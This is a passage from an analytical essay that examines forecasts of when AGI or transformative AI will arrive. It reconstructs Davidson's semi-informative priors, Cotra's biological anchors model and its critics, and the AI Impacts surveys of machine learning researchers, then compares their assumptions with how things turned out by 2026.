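The conversion in the top row uses OpenAI's finding that, over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled in that time. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.

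The evolution row illustrates the computation version. Davidson assumed that AGI would need at least 10²¹ operations, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and put the total for evolution at 10⁴¹. The chance of success therefore reaches 50% at 20 factors of ten above the starting point. GPT-3 had covered about 2.5 of them without producing AGI. If training runs grow by another 3.3 factors of ten by 2036, the chance is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or about 13%.

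The eight figures in the table average about 15%. Davidson acknowledged that the biological comparisons departed somewhat from the spirit of the report, which was supposed to avoid claims about what AGI requires. He included them because their results were broadly similar to those of his other methods. But most of the biological figures are higher than those converted from researcher-years, and they helped raise his central estimate for computation from about 10% to 15%.

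### From three estimates to eight percent

Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He described these weights as intuitive. He then updated them on the fact that AGI had not been built by 2020, which shifted weight from versions under which AGI was fairly likely by then to versions under which it was unlikely.

The final calculation uses a single figure of $1 billion for the largest training run in 2036. Davidson reported a result of 7.5%, which he rounded to 8%. He did not break this down, but his published inputs are detailed enough to reconstruct it approximately:

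| Version | Initial weight | Weight after failure to 2020 | Chance by 2036 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 33% | 4% | 1.4 points |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 26% | 8% | 2.1 points |
| Computation | 30% | 28% | 14% | 3.9 points |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 points |

The contributions add up to 7.4%, close to Davidson's own figure. In this reconstruction, more than half of that comes from the computation version. The comparison with evolution contributes about 2.8 points, although its initial weight was only 15%. If you remove the computation version and keep the other weights in proportion, the estimate falls to just under 5%. The 8% therefore depends heavily on forecasts of computing and a hypothesis about evolution, as well as on the record of past effort.

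Davidson also calculated a low estimate of about 1% and a high estimate of 18%. The low one uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, gives no weight to computation, and assigns a 20% chance to AGI being impossible. The high one uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, gives 80% of the weight to researcher-years and computation, mostly uses late start dates, and assumes a $100 billion training run. He considered both quite extreme because each combines several assumptions that push the result in the same direction. Karnofsky's ten percent is well inside this range, so the report doesn't show that ten percent is too high.

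The central estimate of 20% for 2100 assumes that, after 2036, growth in the number of AI researchers slows to 4.3% a year and spending on the largest training run stops rising.

### What the reviewers objected to

In Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the full report, Davidson mentions three academic reviewers but thanks four people for reviewing the whole text. They were the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Joe Halpern, and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed it together.

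In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson discussed the objection that AI research is not a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, yet the model gives the first year the highest probability. Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic and suggested choosing a later start date, or using a model in which researchers must solve several separate problems before reaching AGI.

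Davidson tested the second suggestion, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%. The calendar-year estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two problems to solve, and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because success in the early years becomes less likely, which leaves more of the 25% for later years. He concluded that other reasonable models would probably change the answer by less than a factor of two.

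That conclusion holds only if nobody knows how many of the problems researchers have already solved. In an appendix, Davidson assumed that three independent problems were still unsolved after 64 years of work. Even with Laplace's very optimistic 50% chance of solving each problem in the first trial, the chance of solving all three by 2036 is 0.8%. Information about the remaining obstacles can matter far more than the choice of model, and Davidson deliberately left that information out of his report.

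In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), Hanson argued that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions and conclusions in the opening pages, so a reader who trusts the calculations can skip the rest. He contrasted this with less ideal papers, where the reader has to search the whole text for key assumptions. The version that Davidson published three months later has a table of the main inputs near the beginning, but a reader still has to go to an appendix to learn that half of the weight on computation belongs to the evolution hypothesis.

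Halpern considered the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. He thought its central figure was as reasonable as any other single number, but he would not have bet money on it. He suspected ten intelligent people could name many relevant factors Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research, or one country attacking another to stop it from building AGI first. He also thought Davidson needed to pay more attention to how the inputs should change after each breakthrough.

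Halpern's main complaint was that a single probability doesn't show how confident anyone should be in it. If you know a coin is fair, you will say the chance of heads is 50%. You may say the same about a coin whose bias you know nothing about, even though you have much less information about that coin. He preferred to keep a set of different probabilities, each with its own weight, and to use a decision rule that accounts for the uncertainty.

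Davidson accepted that the report probably left out unknown factors and called it one perspective rather than a comprehensive analysis. He had wanted to start with the simplest version. He also gave an example of how Halpern's approach could change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Five models have equal weight, and only one implies that AGI is near. Investing is worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises the average will not invest. Someone who minimises the largest possible regret will invest, because investing can turn out at most 1 worse than not investing, while not investing can turn out 2 worse than investing.

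The separate estimates in Davidson's report are far apart. A funder who maximises the average needs only the combined 8%, but one who follows Halpern's rule also needs to know how far apart the estimates are.

### What past failure can show

Davidson found that decades of failed attempts to build AGI are weaker evidence that it is very unlikely to arrive soon than people sometimes argue. Past failure is good evidence against a very high probability. If each calendar year from 1956 counts as a trial, the probability of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed about 20%, however high the first-trial probability. But past failure alone cannot bring the estimate much below 5%.

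A sceptic could start counting as early as 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since then is a full trial, the chance by 2036 is only about 0.2%. But technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world, so a year then should count for less than a year now. When Davidson weighted each year by the growth of the world economy, the period before 1956 came to about 220 trials. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 50%, the chance by 2036 is then 16/(1 + 220 + 64 + 16), or about 5%.

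Someone can therefore reach 1% within this model only with a low first-trial probability, which means believing that a well-informed person in 1956 should already have expected AGI to take many hundreds of years. That view is possible, but the decades of failure since then add very little support to it.

Davidson argued that a method this general need not give respectable odds to every goal. For turning lead into gold, the inputs would be different. Alchemists had been trying for much longer, few people work on the problem today, and a larger initial weight should go to the goal being impossible, whereas human brains show that general intelligence is possible.

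### Running the calculation again in 2026

The isolated person never learns whether AI is close to AGI. Davidson acknowledged that this probably made the estimates for the next few years too high, because the systems of 2021 were clearly not about to become AGI. He suggested that readers confident of this could rule out AGI up to 2025. This cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The passage of time has also lowered the estimate. At the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures in the calendar-year version, with ten years left before the deadline. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%, compared with 4.2% at the end of 2020. Nearly all of the fall comes from having fewer years left, since the yearly chance drops only from 1/364 to 1/370. If the number of researchers has kept growing at 11% a year, the researcher-year version falls from 8% to about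 5%.

Both results would be the same whether AI had made no progress since 1957 or were one small step from AGI. Someone who can see what AI systems do has no reason to lower their estimate just because the calculation gives a smaller number. If progress since 2020 has been faster than they expected, they should probably raise their estimate. The model was a useful starting point in 2021, but it becomes less useful as people learn more about how close AI is to AGI.

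The computation version does reflect one kind of progress, growth in developers' spending. Davidson's central assumption was that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $1 billion, about 217 times the estimated cost of GPT-3. Spending would have to grow 40% a year to reach that level. He reported that spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At a tenfold increase every two years, it would have passed $1 billion in 2025, 11 years earlier than he assumed.

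Early growth in spending doesn't necessarily raise the estimate for 2036. Suppose a $1 billion run has failed to produce AGI by the end of 2026, and computing prices have fallen as fast as Davidson expected. Most of the trials he placed between 2021 and 2036 would then have failed already. If spending stays at $1 billion, the evolution version gives about a 5% chance of AGI in the remaining ten years, compared with 16% for the original sixteen. If spending rises to $100 billion by 2036, it gives about 11%.

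## Estimating from the cost of training: biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to work out what AGI would require, which Davidson's method does not address. Her model estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using quantities from biology as reference points ("anchors"), and then projects when somebody could afford it. The "more than 10%" by 2036 in Karnofsky's summary table comes from this work, which he called the forecast of transformative AI he found most informative.

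On September 18, 2020, Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong and asked for comments. She warned that many of the numbers were still changing and asked readers not to share the charts on social media.

The model estimates the cost of one route to transformative AI, in which a developer trains a single enormous AI model and then runs many copies of it. Cotra thought a mixture of many smaller systems might well be more likely, but the cost of a single AI model is easier to estimate. If a developer can afford to train it by some year, somebody may well have reached transformative AI by then, through this route or a cheaper one.

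### From a brain to a training run

The calculation starts with an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith of how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. His range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, with a central value of about 10¹⁵. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explains the central value by counting signals. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and handling one signal takes roughly one operation. Some research suggests that the branches of a neuron also compute, which would raise the count, but the range allows for a hundredfold error in either direction.

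A machine that performs as many operations as a brain may still be less capable. To estimate the gap, Cotra compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. Paul Christiano had found the inventions 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient. She also compared AI programs with animals. AlphaStar, a program by Google's DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. However, a transformative model could do without many skills that our ancestors needed, and she guessed that this would cut the computation required by a factor of ten. She settled on a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the figure for the brain, with a very wide margin of error.

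Training such a model takes far more computation than running it. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, went through the arithmetic in a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*. A model of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3. Cotra estimated from published results on smaller models that the number of training examples needed grows somewhat more slowly than the number of parameters, which gives about 10¹³ examples for this model.

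The most uncertain input is how long a training example lasts. Cotra called this the effective horizon, meaning roughly how much experience is needed to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, a second may be enough. If a model could learn to do research only by carrying out whole projects and seeing how they turn out, one example might take months. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

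Shah multiplied 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by 10¹³ examples to get 10²⁹ FLOP for each second of horizon. Cotra's estimates centre on 10³⁰. Shah suspected the difference arose because she combined whole probability distributions, while he multiplied their midpoints.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra split the horizons into three ranges, each giving one anchor, and added three more anchors based on other biological quantities. The central values below come from Epoch AI's explanation of the model, and the weights are Cotra's.

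| Anchor | Assumption | Training computation with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A model learns about as efficiently as a person growing up, after an allowance for worse design | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples last from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | The model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but examples last years | 10³³ | 10% |
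| Medium horizon | Examples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even these amounts are not enough | – | 10% |

Each weight is the probability that the anchor describes the cheapest way to train a transformative model.

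A human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, roughly ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. If that much computation were enough to train transformative AI, it should have been very close in 2020, and Cotra saw no sign of that. She therefore set the central estimate for the lifetime anchor far above the raw count, and still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

The evolution figure, which Davidson borrowed, comes from multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds of animal life by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each. The calculation treats every animal as a nematode worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total.

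### When somebody could pay for it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the medium-horizon run would have cost $300,000 trillion. Cotra projected three trends that would close the gap:

- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a total improvement of between 10 and 100,000 times.
- The price of computation halves every two and a half years, and the improvement levels off at roughly a millionfold.
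- The largest budget for one training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, until it hits a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy. Cotra based the ceiling on what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor assumes that the computation needed and the price of computation both halve every two and a half years. It also assumes an American economy of $20 trillion in 2020, growing 3% a year.

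| Year | Computation needed (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ | $300,000 trillion | a few million dollars |
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $19,000 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2036 | 3.6 × 10³² | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | $42 trillion | $45 billion |
| 2040 | 1.2 × 10³² | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $4.6 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10³¹ | 10²⁰ | $290 billion | $420 billion |

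The cost falls below the budget during 2044. Cotra's full model slows the trends as they approach their limits, which makes that date later. It also uses a probability distribution for the computation needed, so for each year it gives the probability that a developer could afford enough.

While budgets are still doubling, the three trends together gain a factor of ten about every two and a half years. Once the budget reaches its ceiling, the next factor of ten takes about four years. A thousandfold error in the size of the brain or the number of examples therefore moves the date by only about 8 to 12 years. Because the trends are so fast, rough inputs can still produce a fairly definite date, but an error in the speed of a trend can change that date a lot.

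### The figures for 2036

With all six anchors combined, the model gives a 10% chance that enough computation will be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. A straight line between the first two dates gives just under 20% by 2036.

The simplified trends show where that probability comes from. In 2036 the largest budget would buy the equivalent of about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is far more than the central estimate for the lifetime anchor, about a third of the one for short horizons, and a thousandth of the one for medium horizons. If each central estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100 either way (one standard deviation), the lifetime anchor contributes about 5 percentage points, short horizons 8, and the genome and medium horizons about 2 each, for a total of 17%. The total is 12% if the uncertainty is a factor of 10, and 21% if it is a factor of 1,000. These figures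 are reconstructions, and Cotra's own distributions have more complicated shapes.

In the 17% version, three quarters of the probability for 2036 comes from two anchors that Cotra gave a combined weight of 25%. She also tried more aggressive inputs, in which their combined weight was 50%. The estimate would be much higher for someone who thinks a model can learn the important tasks from short examples, and a few percent for someone who rules that out.

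The model gives the probability that developers could afford the computation, so Cotra had to use her judgement to turn this into a probability of transformative AI. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years, when developers might have the computing power but lack suitable data, or be held up by safety testing or regulation. She expected them to be too low for dates decades away, because researchers would probably have found another way to build transformative AI by then. She thought these errors roughly cancelled out around the median, which she rounded to 2050, and she considered any median from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

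Cotra told a commenter that her view implied a 10% chance of transformative AI by some year between 2031 and 2036. In her 2022 post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that her bottom line in the draft had been roughly 15% by 2036, close to her overall view at the time. She then raised the figure to 35%.

Karnofsky's "more than 10%" is consistent with the draft, but it doesn't show that Cotra's figure was about 15%. He also gave the model's median as about 2055, a few years later than hers.

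### What the reviewers disputed

According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers argued most about the horizon. Some believed that AI could learn the most important tasks, and perhaps all of them, from much shorter examples than Cotra assumed. For example, a model that has practised adding a good next sentence to a partly finished essay might write a whole one by repeating that step, without needing a million complete attempts. In 2020 it was an open question whether research breaks down into small steps in the same way.

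Shah similarly argued that even if a scientist needed a full year of 40-hour weeks to produce the equivalent of one training example, that would be about 7 million seconds, near the bottom of Cotra's long-horizon range. He moved weight from long horizons to short and medium ones. He also dropped the genome anchor because he saw no reason for a model built like a genome to follow the same scaling patterns as ordinary neural networks.

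But Shah also thought Cotra's budgets were too generous. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final training run, a $1 billion run in 2025 means a $10 billion project, about 40% of Google's annual research budget at the time. He expected further delays from making systems reliable and from a possible public backlash. After these changes, his median was about 2055, within a few years of Cotra's, even though they disagreed about most of the model.

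David Roodman, another colleague, reviewed an early version in April 2020. His main criticism, in a summary quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach to its different frameworks. Cotra averaged the anchors as rival hypotheses, at most one of which describes the cheapest route. If they are treated as imprecise measurements of the same quantity, the more precise ones get more weight, and the combined estimate is narrower than any of them. Nearly all of the probability for 2036 comes from the low end of the combined range, so a narrower estimate could remove most of it.

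### A bound instead of a date

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he heard. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI through one gigantic run of trial and error, and he expected data and training methods to matter as well as computing power. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued for using the model more modestly, to show which probabilities are hard to defend.

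| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two thirds | one third to 90% |

The reasoning is clearest for the later dates. By 2060, if the projections hold, developers will be able to afford nearly any training run that Cotra thought necessary, and researchers will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He would normally take that to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% to allow for the burden of proof.

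The model is less useful for estimating the chance by 2036. Karnofsky pointed out that the model contains plausible scenarios in which enough computation is affordable by then, and that a boom in AI investment could speed up progress in ways the model leaves out. These are good reasons not to call transformative AI by 2036 impossible, but they don't explain why the minimum should be 10% rather than 5%, which would also allow for those scenarios. The argument that someone will find a cheaper route if the expensive one is affordable is also weak for 2036, since most of Cotra's anchors are still unaffordable then. 2036 is also close to the period in which she expected the model to be too optimistic.

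Karnofsky argued against a probability above 50% because every scenario for transformative AI by 2036 needed several uncertain things to go right. If it required training on long-horizon tasks, developers would lack the computing power. If it didn't, 15 years might still be too short to assemble the right data and training environments.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, rejected the whole approach in December 2021. His critique, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy.

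Yudkowsky's first example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but nobody had built human-level AI. A defender of Cotra's method can reply that Moravec left out the computation needed for training, which her model includes. Yudkowsky thought she had repeated Moravec's underlying mistake with a different biological number.

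Yudkowsky argued that brains and chips use computation as differently as they use energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that the two use energy in completely different ways. In his view, comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either turns computation into intelligence. Averaging several such comparisons and putting wide margins around the result doesn't help, he argued, if none of them is evidence about the answer.

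He also thought the estimate was too high. Human engineers can have insights, whereas evolution searches blindly, so the first AGI would probably come from some new method that needs much less computation. Cotra's model does include better algorithms, but treats them as steadily reducing the computation needed for a fixed task. If algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, Yudkowsky argued, then researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power. He found that absurd, because neural networks in 2006 didn't learn properly with more than a few layers, and a faster computer wouldn't have fixed that.

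He also noted that the 2020 report's median of 2050 fits "Platt's Law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had systematically improved as its useful power consumption rose, and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the power consumption of an insect. He thought something like both conditions held for computation, though neither holds for watts. He also quoted passages in which Cotra allows for entirely different methods, and argued that her estimate works as a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive if transformative AI came anywhere near the dates that he or Yudkowsky expected, especially compared with the common view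 that nobody needed to think about it.

The first reply is a good defence of using computation to measure progress, but it gives less support to using the brain as the target. AI can improve steadily with more computation and still reach a transformative level at a thousandth or a thousand times the amount Cotra estimated. The link to the brain depends on comparisons like the one between AlphaStar and a bee, which are hard to score. Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be equally good at, since they do different tasks.

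In his review, Alexander gave two reasons for taking the model somewhat seriously anyway. The first was that natural and artificial devices that do the same job usually differ in efficiency by only a few orders of magnitude, which is within the model's margins. He was also persuaded by the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that growth in computing power drives most progress in AI, partly because researchers find better algorithms once they have the hardware to try them.

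Christiano offered evidence from chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so by that measure hardware mattered more. But Christiano added that no amount of hardware would have let the 1995 software play at the level of 2015, which is close to what Yudkowsky had said about neural networks.

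Alexander's estimate barely changed, because the report's median was close to the dates he already had from surveys and forecasting sites. He also found it slightly suspicious that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, even though their estimates of computation differed enormously. The speed of the trends explains much of this agreement, so the agreement is weak evidence that the anchors are right.

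### How the assumptions turned out

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compared the model's assumptions with data that Epoch AI had since collected. It drew on John Crox's assessment of a later model by Davidson that used similar inputs. Cotra's forecasts of spending and computing prices had been fairly accurate, including the budgets that Shah thought too high. Her forecast of algorithmic progress had been far too low. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they had become about three times as efficient each year.

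This and somewhat faster growth in physical computing power meant that the effective computation available for training had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Over five years, that compounds to a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

The simplified calculation for medium horizons changes in much the same way. If algorithms improve threefold each year from 2020 and everything else stays the same, the cost falls below the budget in 2032 instead of 2044. But this requires a total improvement of more than 500,000 times, which is above the maximum Cotra allowed.

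Cotra's forecast rested mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. She lengthened the study's halving time from 16 months to two to three years, reasoning that researchers could work directly on an image recognition score but could only improve a transformative model indirectly, since none existed. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve, than on easy ones like this benchmark. Cotra wrote in the draft that she had spent less time on this forecast than on any of the model's three other main components.

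The model also treated algorithmic progress as a single known rate. In the comments on the original post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that the rate should have had a wide range of uncertainty, and called this one of the most important improvements still to make. A wider range would have put more probability on early dates, including 2036. Marius Hobbhahn made the same criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), and Hobbhahn's preferred inputs moved the model's median to 2036.

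Alexander concluded that Cotra had built a good model and ruined its answer with one bad parameter. That may be too generous, because it assumes she would have kept her other inputs if the better parameter had produced a median around 2030. She had already given the lifetime anchor less weight partly because its result looked implausibly early, so a surprisingly early median might have led her to revise something else.

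Alexander found Yudkowsky's critique partly right. He agreed that the model's dates were too late, but noted that the new method Yudkowsky expected had not appeared and that AI had kept improving roughly in line with effective computation. Yudkowsky had also suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stall not far beyond GPT-3, but it did not.

Alexander thought the short-horizon anchor had failed, because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and were close to doing tasks that take a day, without being transformative. He seems to have confused how long a task the finished system can complete with Cotra's horizon, which is how long each training example has to be. If a system learns mostly from short examples and can then work for hours, that is some evidence for short horizons, and so for the part of Cotra's model that made 2036 plausible.

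A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, then found what may be another error, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's comparison of human and natural designs was meant to show how far the AI algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain. But it included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given almost the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If he is right, the model applies decades of algorithmic progress to a starting point that has little to do with the algorithms of 2020. At Cotra's own rate of algorithmic progress, starting the same calculation in 2000 would have lowered the requirement for 2020 by a factor of about 250.

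Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this. Shah came close to noticing it in 2020. He pointed out that an estimate based only on the brain would have been the same in 1980, and so would ignore 40 years of improvement in algorithms, but he presumed that the comparison with natural designs solved the problem.

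## What AI researchers expected, and the missing expert consensus

Only one of the three probabilities for 2036 in Karnofsky's table came from people outside Open Philanthropy. He took that figure, about 20%, from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran with four colleagues in May and June 2016. The survey gave his estimate some outside support, but he saw signs that the respondents had not thought very hard about the question. In the second half of his post, he argued that people should take the estimate seriously even though no body of experts had endorsed it.

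### The survey behind the 20%

Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, the team offered payment, kept the survey to about 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. They asked only for "current best guesses" on the opening page, which is reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*.

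The team also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. The respondents had fewer citations on average and had spent 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for the non-respondents. These differences probably didn't skew the results much, since neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates people gave. But the comparison can't show whether the whole field leans towards optimism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists this possible bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

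Each respondent received a random selection of questions. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 259 people answered the question Karnofsky used, about high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). Under the full wording, given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about when the machines would be feasible, not when people would adopt them.

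Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. To combine the two formats, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year.

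The median answers in the first format were a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve that passes close to these points gives about a 19% chance by 2036, although someone who gave these answers would not have estimated the chance for that year.

The averaged curve reached 10% after nine years (2025) and 50% after 45 years (2061). Grace and colleagues didn't state a figure for 2036, so it has to be read from the graph. Karnofsky put it at about 20%, and a later reading gives 25%. Both are well above his minimum of 10%, so the difference hardly matters.

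The choice to average matters more. A few very high answers can pull the average far above the typical answer. If eight researchers say 2% and two say 90%, the median is 2% but the average is about 20%. In the second format, the median answer to the question about the next 20 years, which in effect meant by 2036, was 10%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed a later round of the survey and found that the average was also above the median in the early years for every milestone examined. Averaging is still reasonable, because it takes account of a confident minority that may be right, and Adamczewski was unsure which method was better. But a typical respondent in 2016 gave between 10% and 19% for 2036, depending on the format.

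Part of the 20% also covered years that had already passed when Karnofsky wrote. If the curve stood at 5% after the first five years and the machines had not arrived, the chance that they would arrive in the remaining 15 was about 16%.

### Every task or every job

Grace and colleagues asked a smaller, randomly chosen group about jobs instead. They first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Finally, they gave dates for *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

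The averaged curve for this question reached 50% after 122 years, compared with 45 for high-level machine intelligence. The median answers from AI Impacts show the same gap:

| Milestone | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 15 | 40 | 10% |
| Machines can replace AI researchers | 25 | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labour | 50 | 90 | 0.01% |

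Respondents expected high-level machine intelligence decades before full automation of labour, but it shouldn't arrive first. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come mostly from the questions rather than from differences between the two groups.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a similar gap in all three rounds of their survey and could not explain it. They suggested that working through particular jobs may change people's expectations. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or may imagine employers adopting the machines despite being told not to consider adoption. Also, only the question about tasks told people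 to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Karnofsky noted in the table that slightly different questions, put to a minority of respondents, had produced much later estimates, but he did not give their figure for 2036. The averaged curve for these questions gives full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2036, which is still right at his threshold, but the median answer was only 0.01%.

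The gap also weakens his point that the survey should understate the chance of PASTA, which only has to automate research. When asked specifically about AI researchers, respondents gave a median chance of 1% within 20 years, compared with 10% for machines that could do everything. Both answers can't be right, and the survey doesn't show whether the one about research is too low or the one about every task is too high, so it can't justify raising the 20%.

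Smaller changes to the question also affected the answers. Respondents who gave dates expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance over the same period at 30%. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years on the averaged curve, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

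A third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when such machines would arrive, and 39% said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal. More than half believed they didn't disagree much with the typical AI researcher, although the answers varied widely.

Someone with a settled view would not move from 10% to 0.01% because a question mentioned surgeons first. Many of these answers were probably formed on the spot, and a larger sample would not make them more considered. The survey is decent evidence that many AI researchers did not dismiss the possibility of extremely capable machines by 2036, but poor evidence for a probability of 20% rather than 10%, or 10% rather than 3%.

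### Later surveys and the panels of 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. The 2023 round went to authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 15% of those contacted replied.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
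| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year, and the dates for the two milestones moved in opposite directions. The date for high-level machine intelligence then moved by 13 years in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The 2023 answers are also hard to turn into a figure for 2036. The averaged curve for high-level machine intelligence reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, which implies almost 30% by 2036. The curve for full automation of labour doesn't reach 10% until 2037. Adamczewski combined the two questions, used medians and got a 20% chance by 2048. For that year, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. Adamczewski also found that other writers had reported the earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence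 far more often than the later dates for full automation.

In *FAQ* (October 2025), Grace defended the survey's methods but advised readers to treat its forecasts as rough estimates. A fourth round of the survey was run in 2024, but its results were not yet out.

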